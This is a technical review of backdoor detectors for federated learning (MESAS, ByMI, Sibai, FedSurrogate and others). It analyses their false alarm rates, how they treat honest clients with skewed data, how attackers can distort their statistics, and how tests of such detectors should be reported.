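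The defender can also run fewer tests. Restricting MESAS to the whole model and the last layer gives 36 p-values and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0008, at which the tests again detect seven attackers. The risk is that attackers may keep the backdoor out of the last layer, as they have already done to defeat FoolsGold.

### Calibrating on clean rounds

Instead of correcting a theoretical p-value, the server can find out how small the p-values get when nobody is attacking. It records the smallest p-value from each of $N$ rounds that it believes to be clean. For a new round, it calculates

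$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{clean rounds with a smallest p-value at least as low}\}}{N+1} .$$

If the new round is clean and exchangeable with the others (meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order), the chance that $p_{\text{new}}$ is at most 0.01 is no more than 1%. The server needs at least 99 clean rounds for $p_{\text{new}}$ to get that low. It must use the same layers, metrics and number of clients in every round, but the metrics needn't be symmetric, the tests independent or their p-values accurate, because any peculiarity of the tests affects the clean rounds too.

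Exchangeability is doubtful because updates shrink as the model converges, and the skew across clients may change too. Clean rounds from the first week of training may therefore be a poor guide to the tenth. Recent rounds are a better guide, but the server has less evidence that they are clean.

An attack during the calibration rounds makes the detector less sensitive. With 99 calibration rounds and a level of 1%, the server raises an alarm only when the new round has a lower p-value than all 99. If one of them contained an attack with a p-value of 0.0000004, later attacks trigger an alarm only if their p-values are even lower. With 999 rounds, the cut-off is the tenth lowest p-value, and one attack barely changes it. An attacker who behaves honestly until calibration ends does not reduce the detector's sensitivity.

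A test can have the correct false alarm rate and still treat one client unfairly. Suppose a federation has 2,000 clients and draws twenty at random each round, so the only clinic that treats a rare disease takes part in 1% of rounds. If the clinic triggers an alarm every time it appears and no other honest client ever does, the overall rate is exactly the intended 1%, but the clinic never contributes to the model. Calibrating separately on rounds that include the clinic would protect it, but collecting 99 such rounds would take about 9,900 rounds of training. The server would also need evidence other than the clinic's updates that the clinic is honest.

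The calculation of $p_{\text{new}}$ is an example of conformal prediction, a family of methods that turns past errors into guarantees about new cases. Federated learning researchers use these methods for a different purpose. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) and *Partial Model Sharing Improves Byzantine Resilience in Federated Conformal Prediction* (2026) aim to give prediction intervals that contain the right answer a stated share of the time despite malicious clients. (A Byzantine participant is one that may send anything.) That guarantee applies to the model's predictions and doesn't limit how often the server flags an honest client. The second paper also assumes that the server knows how many clients are malicious, and it models their attack as random noise added to updates, which is much cruder than a backdoor.

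Some detectors calibrate without a separate clean period. *GShield* (2025) groups clients by cosine similarity and fits a normal distribution to benign behaviour, without clean auxiliary data or assumptions about how clients' data are distributed. The fitted distribution gives a false alarm rate for any cut-off. For example, 0.27% of values in a normal distribution lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. This rate is accurate only if the normal distribution fits well. Other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation can have up to 11% of values beyond that cut-off, and skewed data is a likely source of long tails.

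A mathematical bound can replace the fit if it limits the probability of a false alarm. *FLAegis* (2025) describes an earlier detector that flags a client when its score falls below a threshold. The detector sets this threshold from a bound on the probability that a benign client scores above it. A false alarm happens when a benign client scores below the threshold, so the bound as printed doesn't limit false alarms. The inequality in either the flagging rule or the bound may be reversed.

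### Detectors with a stated error rate

A few detectors are designed to limit the error rate among the clients they flag. In *ByMI* (2024), Qian, Wang and colleagues control the false discovery rate, so with a target of 10%, on average at most a tenth of the flagged machines are honest. They avoid p-values because the usual ones rely on approximations. The same test statistic may follow a chi-square or a normal distribution, depending on how the number of parameters compares with the amount of data, and in a large model it is hard to know which applies.

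Their method checks whether a client differs from the rest in the same way twice:

1. Each client randomly splits its data into halves and sends the server a gradient from each, $g_{1j}$ and $g_{2j}$. The gradient gives the direction in which the parameters should change to reduce the error.
2. The server computes a robust average $\hat g$ of the first gradients.
3. It gives each client the score
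$$W_j = (g_{1j} - \hat g)^{\top}\,\Omega\,(g_{2j} - \hat g),$$
where the matrix $\Omega$ puts the parameters on a common scale.
4. It flags clients with scores of at least $L$, the smallest positive cut-off $\ell$ for which
$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -\ell\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge \ell\}} \le \alpha .$$

If a client differs from the average only by chance, its two halves are equally likely to deviate in the same direction or in opposite directions, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of scores below $-\ell$ therefore estimates how many honest clients score above $\ell$. A poisoned client's halves deviate in the same direction, which gives it a large positive score.

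The 1 in the numerator makes the method unsuitable for small rounds. Even with no negative scores, the server must flag at least ten clients to meet a 10% target and at least twenty to meet a 5% target. A round of twenty clients with an honest majority has at most nine attackers, so the server can't meet either target by flagging attackers alone. Qian and colleagues illustrate the method with 150 machines, of which 14 are Byzantine. If the server flagged only those 14, the strictest target it could meet would be about 7%.

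A more serious problem for skewed federations is the assumption that all honest data come from one distribution. The clinic with the rare disease deviates the same way in both halves of its data, just as an attacker does. Splitting the data therefore separates chance deviations from lasting ones, but it can't separate honest skew from an attack. If 100 honest clients all have different kinds of data and all get positive scores, the fraction is 1/100 for a small enough cut-off, and at a target of 10% the server flags every one of them.

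Qian and colleagues give a bound for scores that are not quite symmetric. If the chance of a positive score differs from one half by at most $\epsilon$, the false discovery rate is at most $\alpha(1 + 5\epsilon)$. The printed bound allows any $\epsilon$, but with 100 positive scores, $\epsilon$ is one half and the bound at $\alpha = 10\%$ is 35%, while the actual rate is 100%. The bound is presumably meant for small $\epsilon$, so it offers no protection under strong skew.

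The method also assumes that each client computes its two gradients from its data. An attacker who wants the average of its gradients to differ from $\hat g$ by $d$ can send two gradients that differ from $\hat g$ by $d + e$ and $d - e$. If $\Omega$ is the identity matrix, the score is $\lVert d \rVert^2 - \lVert e \rVert^2$, which is negative whenever $e$ is longer than $d$. The attacker then passes the test, and its negative score can also raise the cut-off for its accomplices.

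Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, extend the method to networks without a server, where each machine tests its neighbours and cuts its incoming links from those it flags. They too claim to control the false discovery rate without restrictive distributional assumptions. However, they still assume that all honest machines' data come from the same distribution, which is the most important restriction here. If each machine applies Qian and colleagues' cut-off only to its neighbours, it needs at least ten suspicious neighbours for a target false discovery rate of 10%.

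Controlling the false discovery rate does not limit how many attackers escape detection. *False Discovery Rate Based Distributed Detection in the Presence of Byzantines* (2012) shows this for networks of sensors that report p-values on whether a target is present. Malicious sensors report p-values that are too large, which lowers the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold. The false discovery rate stays at its required level, but the network detects fewer targets. *Distributed Multiple Testing with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) also addresses corrupted p-values. In MESAS the server calculates the p-values itself, so attackers can influence them only through their updates. If they succeeded, a defender who monitors only the false alarm rate would see no change.

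## Combining the metrics and acting on a flag

Each metric has its own test, but the server needs one decision per client. It can flag every client that is unusual on any metric, merge the metrics into a joint score, or train a classifier on examples of honest and poisoned models. These rules penalise different kinds of deviation, so a benign outlier can pass one and fail another. The server must then decide whether to exclude a flagged client or respond in another way.

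### Removing clients metric by metric

MESAS is short for Metric-Cascades. Krauß and Dmitrienko run the cascade as follows:

1. Test each metric separately, with the three comparisons and the three-sigma rule.
2. For each metric that raises an alarm, split the clients into two clusters by their values on that metric. Agglomerative clustering does this by starting with every value on its own and merging the closest groups until only two remain.
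3. Mark the clients in the smaller cluster as malicious.
4. After going through all the metrics, remove every marked client and return to step 1 with the rest. When no test raises an alarm, average the remaining updates.

In the earlier example with nine attackers among twenty clients, the t-test raises an alarm, the clustering separates the attackers from the honest clients, and the server removes the nine. The eleven remaining values are evenly spaced around their median, so the second pass finds nothing and the loop stops.

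The cascade can catch a backdoor that shows up on only one metric. In the same run, EUCL can catch attackers who send long updates, and MAX can catch those who change one parameter drastically.

An honest client, however, has to look ordinary on every metric. The clustering always returns two groups, so a false alarm on any metric removes at least one honest client, unless the groups are the same size and the majority assumption doesn't determine which to remove. Each metric can mark only a minority, but three metrics that mark seven, seven and six different clients would together remove all twenty. This may be why MESAS excluded 81% of the honest clients in the run mentioned earlier.

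The repetition can remove a majority too, even on a single metric. Suppose all twenty clients are honest hospitals of three kinds:

| Hospitals | Number | Values |
|---|---|---|
| General | 7 | 1.00 to 1.06 |
| Heart | 4 | 1.20 to 1.23 |
| Children's | 9 | 1.50 to 1.58 |

At 0.03, the significance level for inter-client skew, the cascade makes three passes. In the first, the t-test gives a p-value of 0.004 and the clustering groups the general and heart hospitals together, so the server excludes the nine children's hospitals. In the second, the t-test on the other eleven gives 0.012, and the server excludes the four heart hospitals. In the third, the seven general hospitals are evenly spaced, so the loop stops. The server has excluded thirteen honest clients out of twenty, starting with the largest of the three groups. Each pass applied the majority assumption correctly to the clients that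 were left, but the seven remaining hospitals are not a majority of the round.

The same thing is likely to happen in the next round, because the hospitals' data hasn't changed. The children's hospitals may even stand out more, because the global model now learns only from the general hospitals. As the model fits their scans, the general hospitals' updates shrink, while the children's hospitals keep sending large corrections that the server discards. The gap between the two groups then grows relative to the scatter among the general hospitals.

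### Scoring the metrics jointly

Huang and colleagues give each client one score, based on Manhattan distance, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. For each metric $x$, the server adds up the differences between client $i$ and all the others:

$$x'_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \lvert x_i - x_j \rvert .$$

This sum depends on the majority assumption. If nine attackers share one value and eleven honest clients share another, with a distance $M$ between the two values, each attacker's sum is $11M$ and each honest client's is $9M$. With ten on each side, all the sums are equal and the metric can't distinguish attackers from honest clients.

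The server puts a client's three sums into a vector $\mathbf{x}'_i$ and calculates

$$\delta_i = \sqrt{\mathbf{x}'^{\top}_i\, \Sigma^{-1}\, \mathbf{x}'_i},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the sums across clients, which records how much each one varies and how they vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, a step known as whitening, puts the metrics on one scale and allows for the overlap between them.

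An example with two metrics shows what whitening does. Let $a$ and $b$ be a client's values, measured in standard deviations from the average, and let the correlation between the metrics be 0.9. The score is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{a^2 - 1.8\,ab + b^2}{0.19}} .$$

A client at (2, 2) scores 2.1, while a client at (2, −2) scores 8.9. Both are two standard deviations from the average on each metric, so testing each metric separately would treat them alike. Their combined scores differ because the two metrics nearly always rise together, which makes a client that is high on both only mildly unusual. If the values follow a joint normal distribution, about 12% of honest clients are at least as unusual as (2, 2), and practically none are as unusual as (2, −2).

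The joint score therefore stays relatively low for an honest client whose metrics follow the usual pattern but are more extreme, for instance because it has more data and takes more training steps. The score is higher when a client's metrics don't vary together as they usually do. Such a client might be an attacker who has shortened a poisoned update, or an honest one with missing classes whose changes are concentrated in the last layer. When two metrics are almost duplicates, the score becomes too sensitive to small differences between them. At a correlation of 0.99, a client only 0.2 standard deviations above average on one metric and 0.2 below on the other scores 2.8.

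The worked example measures each client from the average, but the published score uses the raw sums, so it measures distance from zero even though the covariance matrix describes scatter around the mean. This can reverse the ranking. Suppose the sums average 4 and 2 standard deviations, again with a correlation of 0.9. A client at the average, (4, 2), scores 5.4, while a client at (3, 3), which is below average on the first metric and above average on the second, scores only 3.1. Measured from the average, they would score 0 and 4.5. Subtracting the mean sums first would fix this.

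Huang and colleagues also write that a higher score means a less divergent update, and that the server aggregates the high scorers. But on any single metric, a client further from the others has a larger sum and therefore a higher score, so the server should presumably keep the low scorers.

### How attackers distort the covariance

The server calculates the covariance from all the clients in the round, including the attackers. In the two-metric example, suppose eleven honest clients scatter around (0, 0) and nine attackers scatter in the same way around (2, −2). The covariance matrix changes from

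$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{to}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1.99 & -0.09 \\ -0.09 & 1.99 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The correlation has almost vanished because the attackers have made disagreement between the metrics look normal. They have also pulled the average towards themselves. A client in the middle of the attackers' group now scores 1.1 instead of 8.9. An honest client at (2, 2) scores 2.2, so the server would remove the honest client before a typical attacker.

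A lone attacker at (2, −2) among nineteen honest clients still scores 3.9, well above the honest outlier's 2.1. When all attackers submit the same extreme values, each can score at most 4.4 if one client in twenty is an attacker and 1.1 if nine are, the same limits as under the three-sigma rule. A common remedy is to estimate the mean and covariance from the most tightly packed majority of points. This would recover the honest correlation here, but if general hospitals formed that majority, the estimates would describe only them, and every other hospital would look even more extreme.

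Whitening also limits how many metrics the server can use. Huang and colleagues note that the clients must outnumber the metrics, or the covariance matrix has no inverse. Three metrics need at least four clients, and the 114 values per client in MESAS would need at least 115, so a round with twenty clients can't use them all.

A joint score ranks the clients but doesn't determine how many to remove. If the server keeps a fixed share of them, it will exclude honest clients even when nobody is attacking. M-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates, works this way. The *Supplementary Material for Sibai* (2025) has M-Krum keep 30% of clients, or six out of twenty. If eleven of the twenty are honest, the server excludes at least five of them even with a perfect ranking, and if all twenty are honest, it excludes fourteen. With a cut-off on the score, the server removes only the clients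 that exceed it, which may be none, but someone has to choose the cut-off.

### Learning the rule from simulated attacks

Sibai, the detector of Götz and colleagues, learns its decision rule from examples. It processes a model in four steps:

1. Cut the model into slices and compress each one by principal component analysis, fitted before training. Add each slice's Euclidean and cosine distances from the same slice of the global model, and join everything into one vector.
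2. Feed the vectors of two models through twin networks, which have the same architecture and each reduce their input to 512 numbers.
3. Calculate the Euclidean distance between the two outputs.
4. Pass that distance to a small decision network, which returns a number from 0 to 1, the estimated probability that one of the pair is malicious.

Training the twins uses triplets. Each contains an anchor $a$, which is a global model, a benign local model $p$ and a malicious one $n$. In its usual form, the training loss is

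$$\max\bigl(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\bigr),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the twins' outputs. The loss falls to zero once the malicious model is further from the anchor than the benign one by at least the margin $m$. The networks thus learn a distance of their own, in which honest models lie close to the global model even if their parameters have moved a long way.

The examples come from 520 simulated federations, each with eleven honest clients and nine attackers. The attackers use one of five methods: a pixel trigger, a faint noise pattern across the whole picture, mislabelled pictures of an unusual kind, a trigger already present in some photographs, or random false labels. Götz and colleagues dropped poisoned models with backdoor accuracy below 45%, reasoning that such weak backdoors are hard to recognise and do little harm. This left 5,720 honest models and 4,145 malicious ones.

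This approach has an advantage over the other two in handling benign outliers. The cascade and the joint score use no examples of honest clients with missing classes, so they can measure only how far such a client is from the others in its round. Sibai's training set includes 63 federations with inter-client skew, containing 693 honest models, so the networks can learn that some large changes are harmless. However, they can learn this only for the kinds of skew in the simulation. A clinic whose scans come from an unusual machine may resemble nothing in the training set, and its score is then hard to predict. The simulated attackers who disguise their updates also all have IID data, so the training set has no examples of disguised attackers with skewed data.

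The published results are strong within those limits. In a test of mild skew, where each client replaced 30% of its other classes with pictures of its main class, Sibai classified every client correctly when attackers poisoned half their data. When attackers poisoned less, it missed one of the nine attackers in one of five tests and flagged no honest clients. In another 180 runs, where attackers disguised their updates, it missed at most three of the nine per run and again flagged no honest clients.

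That amounts to 1,980 correct verdicts on honest clients, but they are far from independent. The 180 runs use the same random seed so that chance doesn't affect the comparison. In nearly all the pixel-trigger runs where Sibai caught every attacker, the global model ended with a backdoor accuracy of exactly 1.08%, which suggests that the honest models were the same each time. The 1,980 verdicts may therefore cover little more than eleven distinct honest models. A detector that flagged one honest client in five would still clear all eleven about 9% of the time.

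All these tests also use the five attacks Sibai was trained on, so they don't show how it handles new ones. Götz and colleagues report high detection rates even when clients' datasets differ strongly, but the supplement's detailed results on skewed data cover only mild skew. Sibai needs just under 24 hours of training before the federation starts. After that it takes 5.27 seconds per round, compared with 37.25 for MESAS on the same task.

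### How likely a flagged client is to be honest

The right response to a flag depends on what share of flagged clients are honest, which varies with the number of attackers. In one CIFAR-10 experiment with four attackers among twenty clients, Abacha and colleagues report that FedSurrogate flagged 99.8% of the malicious clients and 9.1% of the honest ones. It therefore flagged an average of about 4.0 attackers and 1.5 honest clients per round, so roughly a quarter of the flags were wrong. If the rates stayed the same with a single attacker, nearly two thirds of the flags would be wrong, and with no attackers all of them would be.

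Excluding every flagged client is therefore reasonable during a known attack and wasteful in a quiet federation. The server can instead reduce a flagged client's weight. The table shows the shares of the average that a lone flagged clinic and a group of nine flagged attackers would have in a round of twenty, if the server flags nobody else:

| Weight of flagged clients | Clinic's share | Nine attackers' share |
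|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 45% |
| 0.7 | 3.6% | 36% |
| 0.3 | 1.6% | 20% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

At a weight of 0.3, the clinic keeps about a third of its influence, and its contributions could add up over many rounds. But nine attackers at the same weight would still make up a fifth of the average, as much as four unflagged attackers would, and their influence adds up too. A low weight therefore works better for isolated flags than for a large flagged group.

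Some methods weight every client from the start instead of first sorting clients into honest and malicious. FLTrust compares each client with a reference model that the server trains on a small trusted dataset. According to the *Supplementary Material for Sibai*, it usually gave malicious models weights too low for them to have a tangible effect, so Götz and colleagues counted any client with a weight below 0.09 as filtered out. An honest but unusual client with a weight of 0.08 would have little more influence than if it were excluded.

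Clipping is also a form of down-weighting, since cutting an update to a third of its length is the same as multiplying it by one third. It is a mild penalty for an honest client flagged for a long update, but it does nothing to a poisoned update of ordinary length.

One round in the experiments of Krauß and Dmitrienko allows a rough comparison under inter-client skew, with nine attackers among twenty clients:

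| Treatment | Main-task accuracy (%) | Backdoor accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 38.72 | 77.37 |
| Clipping | 37.76 | 75.60 |
| Clipping with noise | 23.70 | 64.32 |
| Weights from FLTrust | 26.81 | 81.61 |
| Weights from FoolsGold | 37.00 | 76.03 |
| Exclusion by MESAS | 37.52 | 2.37 |
| Average of the honest models only | 32.45 | 12.71 |

Only exclusion stopped the backdoor. The comparison is confounded, however, because the methods use different criteria to identify suspicious clients, and clipping applies to every client. Weighting can't help if the weights go to the wrong clients, and FLTrust evidently gave the attackers too much weight.

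If MESAS had removed exactly the nine attackers, its result would have been the average of the honest models, and the last two rows would match. They differ, so MESAS must have kept a different set of clients. Its backdoor accuracy was lower than the honest average's, so it probably also excluded some honest clients. In this round, that raised accuracy by five points, perhaps because the dropped models had drifted furthest. One round isn't enough to tell what the global model would lose if those clients were permanently excluded.

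### Holding a client for a second check

The server can also set a flagged update aside and examine it with a second test. The behavioural probes suit this second check because they use information that the weight metrics discard, and running them on four or five suspects takes much less computation than running them on every client. If the first test wrongly flags 9% of honest clients and an independent second test flags 10% of those, fewer than 1% of honest clients fail both. The gain is smaller in practice, because the skew that made a client's weights look odd often makes its behaviour odd too. If the second test flags 60% of the honest clients that failed the first, more than 5% still fail both. Requiring an update to fail both tests also gives attackers another chance to pass. If the second test catches 90% of the attackers sent to it, the two tests together can't catch more than 90%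 of all attackers.

Adding a held update two rounds later may push the global model in a slightly wrong direction, because the client computed the update from a version that the server has since replaced. The server could instead let the client train again from the current model and check the new update. In a federation of twenty hospitals, someone could also call the hospital and ask what scans it holds, which isn't possible with thousands of phones.

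Keeping a record of past flags is another way to delay the decision. *FLIFRA* (Anley, Genovese and colleagues, 2025) combines a filter on each round's updates with a reputation for each client that rises or falls over time. On three cybersecurity datasets with 10% to 40% poisoning, the paper reports higher accuracy than plain averaging, Krum and the trimmed mean, including when clients' data differed greatly. It tests data poisoning in general rather than backdoors specifically. A reputation protects an honest client from one unlucky round, but it doesn't help an honest client whose data is always unusual.

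### Rescuing and replacing clients

FedSurrogate combines several of these responses. After clustering the clients by their critical layers, the server needs a largest cluster of at least eleven clients out of twenty to trust, so at most nine become suspects. It then uses the alignment score described earlier to correct the grouping:

1. Rescale the round's scores to run from 0 to 1, and average each client's score over all the rounds in which it has appeared.
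2. Move trusted clients with unusually high averages to the suspects. The limit is $q_3 + 1.5\,(q_3 - q_1)$, where $q_1$ and $q_3$ are the quartiles of the trusted clients' scores.
3. Rescue every suspect whose average is at or below
$$\varepsilon = \min(\zeta,\ \text{median of the suspects' scores}),$$
with the cap $\zeta$ set to 0.4.

Abacha and colleagues say the median makes the rule adapt. During a strong attack, most suspects are malicious and have high scores, so the cap applies and the server rescues few of them. When most suspects are honest, the median is low and the server can rescue more.

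However, if no two scores are equal, the server can readmit only about half the suspects at most, because only about half can score at or below their own median. With nine honest suspects and no attackers, it readmits at most five and treats the rest as malicious. With six honest suspects and three attackers, it can readmit only five of the six honest ones. The server can also readmit too many suspects. If all nine are attackers and their median score is below 0.4, it readmits five of them.

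The choice of cap strongly affects how many honest clients are excluded. In a test on CIFAR-10, a cap of 0.1 wrongly excluded 24.7% of honest clients and a cap of 0.4 excluded 3.7%, while both caught 99.8% of attackers. A cap of 0.5 caught fewer attackers. Abacha and colleagues chose 0.4 based on this test, which required knowing which clients were attackers. The operator of a real server wouldn't know this and would have to assume that 0.4 also suits its own clients. In the main CIFAR-10 results from Abacha and colleagues, which used the same cap, false positive rates were 5.2% to 9.1%, all higher than the 3.7% in the test used to choose it.

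If the server doesn't rescue a suspect, it still includes the suspect's model in the average but first replaces the critical layers. It copies them from the trusted or rescued client whose update is closest to the suspect's in those layers, measured by cosine distance, and leaves the other layers unchanged. It then averages all twenty models, with a weight of 1 for trusted clients, 0.7 for rescued ones and 0.3 for those with replaced layers.

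If the suspect is an attacker, replacing its critical layers should remove the backdoor and keep what the client learned about the ordinary task. If it is an honest outlier, it keeps some influence, which it would lose under exclusion. But the critical layers are the ones where clients disagree most, so they are probably where the effect of the clinic's rare scans is clearest. The server overwrites those layers and keeps the ones in which the clinic was more like the other clients.

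Choosing the most similar donor is also risky. If the server flags three of four attackers but classifies the fourth as trusted, the fourth is likely to be the closest match for the other three. The server would then copy the fourth attacker's poisoned layers into all three flagged models. The fourth attacker's weight in those layers would rise from 1 to 1.9 out of a total of 17.9, or 10.6% of the average. If the server had excluded the three flagged models instead, that share would be 5.9%. Restricting donors to clients that have been trusted for many rounds would reduce this risk.

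In an ablation, which tests a method with parts added or removed, Abacha and colleagues found that every component of FedSurrogate improved main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10. The rescue step gave the largest gain, 1.56 percentage points, so correcting false positives improved accuracy more than replacing layers did. The benefit of replacement depends on how well the donor matches the suspect. Selecting donors by Euclidean distance instead of cosine distance cut main-task accuracy from 87.92% to 85.86% and left backdoor accuracy almost unchanged. That 2.06-point loss is larger than the gain from any single component. If the two experiments are comparable, a server that picks donors by Euclidean distance would do better to skip replacement.

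## Checking the detector on skewed data

In a simulation, researchers choose which clients are attackers, so they can count how many honest clients a detector wrongly flags. The operator of a live federation doesn't know who the attackers are, so estimates of a detector's error rates have to come from simulations. The estimates apply to a real federation only if the simulated honest clients are as varied as the real ones.

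### Three recipes for skewed data

Most experiments divide a public dataset such as CIFAR-10 among imaginary clients. The most common recipe draws each client's class shares from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ sets how uneven the shares are. With ten classes, the chance that two random pictures from the same client belong to the same class averages

$$\frac{\alpha+1}{10\,\alpha+1},$$

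which is close to 10% when $\alpha$ is large, 19% at 0.9, 25% at 0.5 and 40% at 0.2. In runs by Subramanian and colleagues at 0.3, a client's largest class made up 45.9% of its data on average. The recipe produces few missing classes unless $\alpha$ is small. For a client with 400 pictures, the expected number of pictures of any given class falls below one about 3% of the time at 0.9 and 24% of the time at 0.3. Another version of the recipe divides each class among the clients, which also makes some datasets larger than others, so a report should state the version as well as the parameter.

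The second recipe gives every client one dominant class. With ten classes, that class makes up a share $0.1 + 0.9q$ of the client's pictures, where the rate $q$ is between 0 and 1, so $q = 0.5$ gives 55%. All clients are equally skewed, so the recipe never produces a client that is much more unusual than the rest.

To create inter-client skew, Krauß and Dmitrienko give each client a random subset of the classes, flipping a coin for each class and client, so each client holds about half the classes. In the federation of twenty clients they generated, each client holds between two and eight classes, and the rarest classes, deer and dogs, each appear at seven clients. This is the harshest of the three recipes, but it almost never produces a client like the only clinic that treats a rare disease, because the chance that exactly one of twenty clients holds a given class is $20/2^{20}$, or about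 one in 52,000.

All three recipes vary only the labels, but in a real federation, one hospital's scanner may also produce darker images than another's, and a clinic's mix of patients may change over the year. The recipes also treat all clients alike, so they don't create groups such as general and children's hospitals. A defender can add these cases by hand, for example by removing one class from every client except one, or by darkening the images of three clients. Krauß and Dmitrienko mention giving different clients different kinds of skew, which is a step in this direction.

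### What a test should report

A useful test report contains at least the following:

- main-task accuracy and backdoor accuracy, next to those of the previous global model and of the average of the honest models
- the false positive rate and the false negative rate, both overall and for individual clients
- the false positive rate in rounds without an attack
- results from several random seeds, each of which deals out the data and picks the attackers afresh.

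Main-task accuracy and backdoor accuracy alone can make a useless detector look good. In Krauß and Dmitrienko's standard experiment, the global model starts the round with a main-task accuracy of 62.99% and a backdoor accuracy of 1.90%. A server that rejected all twenty updates would keep exactly those figures. It would seem to have stopped the attack without losing accuracy, although it had excluded every honest client and learned nothing. In a single round, only the false positive rate of 100% would reveal this. Over many rounds, the main-task accuracy would reveal it too, because the model would stop improving.

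Results for rounds without an attack should be reported separately because attackers' extreme updates can make honest clients look more normal. Krauß and Dmitrienko criticise another detector, BayBFed, for lacking a test in which all clients were honest, but the results in their own tables also come only from rounds with attackers.

A single seed can give a misleading result. In one test with dominant classes, Krum, which keeps only one update, let through a backdoor with 92.86% accuracy. When the attackers rescaled their updates, Krum happened to keep an honest one, and backdoor accuracy was 5.27%. Krauß and Dmitrienko point out that slight changes to a few models can decide whether Krum keeps a poisoned update or an honest one. Their own results come mainly from seed 42. They spot-checked three other seeds but report only that the results were similar.

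The seed also determines which honest clients the detector is tested on. In Subramanian and colleagues' inter-client federation, two of the twenty clients hold only two classes each. If the experimenter picks nine attackers at random, there is a 19% chance that both will be among them, leaving no honest client with only two classes in the test. Averaging over the rounds of one run doesn't fix this, because the clients stay the same. The ± figures reported with their accuracies describe variation over the last 100 rounds of a run, so they don't measure how accuracy would vary with a different set of clients.

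### Nine of eleven honest clients excluded

The clean-label attack stamps the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the attacker's target class. Krauß and Dmitrienko report that MESAS had a false negative rate of 81% against this attack. Their paper counts honest models as positives, so MESAS excluded 81% of the honest models. Under the usual definition, the same rate would mean that it accepted 81% of the backdoored ones.

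Their result for a simple clustering defence confirms this. They report a false positive rate of 100%, a false negative rate of 81% and correct verdicts on 10% of the clients. If honest models are the positives, the defence accepted all nine attackers and excluded nine of the eleven honest clients. That leaves two correct verdicts out of twenty, which matches the reported 10%. If malicious models were the positives, a false negative rate of 81% would mean that the defence missed 7.3 of the nine attackers, which is impossible. In the terms used here, MESAS therefore had a false positive rate of 82% (nine out of eleven) and a false negative rate of zero in the clean-label test.

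The counts in the text are less consistent than the rates. Krauß and Dmitrienko write that MESAS had "two FPs" against each of two quite different attacks. By the same convention, this would mean that it accepted two attackers each time. But the resulting models have exactly the same main-task accuracy, 63.15%, which is unlikely if each average included two poisoned models, since the attacks produced different ones. The accuracies would match if MESAS averaged the same nine honest models both times, so "FP" here probably means an excluded honest client. The paper also gives an error rate of 0.09% for another test, but one mistake in eleven is 0.09 as a fraction, or 9%.

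On this reading, MESAS performed as follows against six backdoors. All the clients had IID data:

| Attack | Honest clients excluded, of 11 | Main-task accuracy (%) | Backdoor accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright square in the corner | 0 | 63.57 | 1.85 |
| Cars in front of a striped background | 1 | 63.36 | 0.00 |
| One airline's planes labelled as trucks | 2 | 63.15 | 2.55 |
| One whole class relabelled | 2 | 63.15 | 0.20 |
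| Faint noise over the whole picture | 5 | 62.82 | 0.05 |
| Clean-label | 9 | 62.18 | 3.71 |

Neither backdoor accuracy nor main-task accuracy shows much sign that honest clients have been excluded. Backdoor accuracy stays low because it depends on whether poisoned models enter the average, and two honest models are as free of the backdoor as eleven. Main-task accuracy falls by only 1.4 points between the first row and the last. With IID data, each client's pictures resemble everyone else's, so nine clients can be excluded without losing any class. Under inter-client skew, the same nine might hold most of the examples of a class, and a report would need the accuracy for each class to show the loss.

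Excluding honest clients also makes it more dangerous to miss an attacker. One attacker that gets past the filter supplies a twelfth of the average if the filter keeps all eleven honest clients, but a third if it keeps only two.

Krauß and Dmitrienko attribute this result to the single honest outlier mentioned earlier. They treat that outlier as a coincidence, but honest outliers are to be expected under inter-client skew.

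### MESAS under inter-client skew

Krauß and Dmitrienko tested MESAS under inter-client skew with their standard attack on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, with nine attackers among twenty clients. They ran the test after 50 honest rounds, in round one, and in round 50 of a federation of 100 clients from which the server draws twenty. Each cell gives main-task accuracy and then backdoor accuracy, in per cent:

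| Model | After 50 rounds | Round one | 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global model before the round | 36.51 / 5.18 | 59.52 / 8.17 | 59.26 / 9.54 |
| Average of all clients | 38.72 / 77.37 | 32.57 / 80.85 | 46.00 / 70.58 |
| Average of honest clients | 32.45 / 12.71 | 36.09 / 37.97 | 40.47 / 15.14 |
| MESAS | 37.52 / 2.37 | 35.08 / 41.64 | 40.95 / 2.00 |
| FLTrust | 26.81 / 81.61 | 57.27 / 23.02 | 47.00 / 24.26 |
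| Coordinate-wise median | 17.04 / 52.75 | 21.10 / 62.05 | 22.60 / 51.86 |
| M-Krum | 18.07 / 89.55 | 10.05 / 99.96 | 18.16 / 93.85 |

After 50 rounds, MESAS reduced backdoor accuracy to 2.37%, while the ten other defences left it between 52.75% and 89.55%. MESAS also did best with 100 clients. These are the strongest published results for a detector under this kind of skew.

Krum, FLTrust and M-Krum did well on equally skewed clients but poorly under inter-client skew. With one dominant class per client, backdoor accuracy was 5.27% under Krum, 8.40% under FLTrust and 13.11% under M-Krum. After 50 rounds of inter-client skew, it was 89.07%, 81.61% and 89.55%, respectively. The attackers in the first test were stronger, since they poisoned 30% of their pictures and rescaled their updates. Part of the difference may come from the starting model, which was much less accurate in the inter-client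 test, but the comparison supports Krauß and Dmitrienko's complaint that earlier defences had passed an easier test.

In round one, MESAS left a backdoor accuracy of 41.64%, close to the 37.97% from averaging the honest clients alone. Those clients had not trained on the trigger, but their average assigned many pictures to the attacker's class by mistake, so even a perfect detector would have done no better than that. FLTrust had a lower backdoor accuracy, 23.02%, apparently because it changed the model less. Its main-task accuracy stayed near the starting value, and Krauß and Dmitrienko saw it give updates very small weights in most of their experiments. Discarding the round would have been better still, with a main-task accuracy of 59.52% and a backdoor accuracy of 8.17%.

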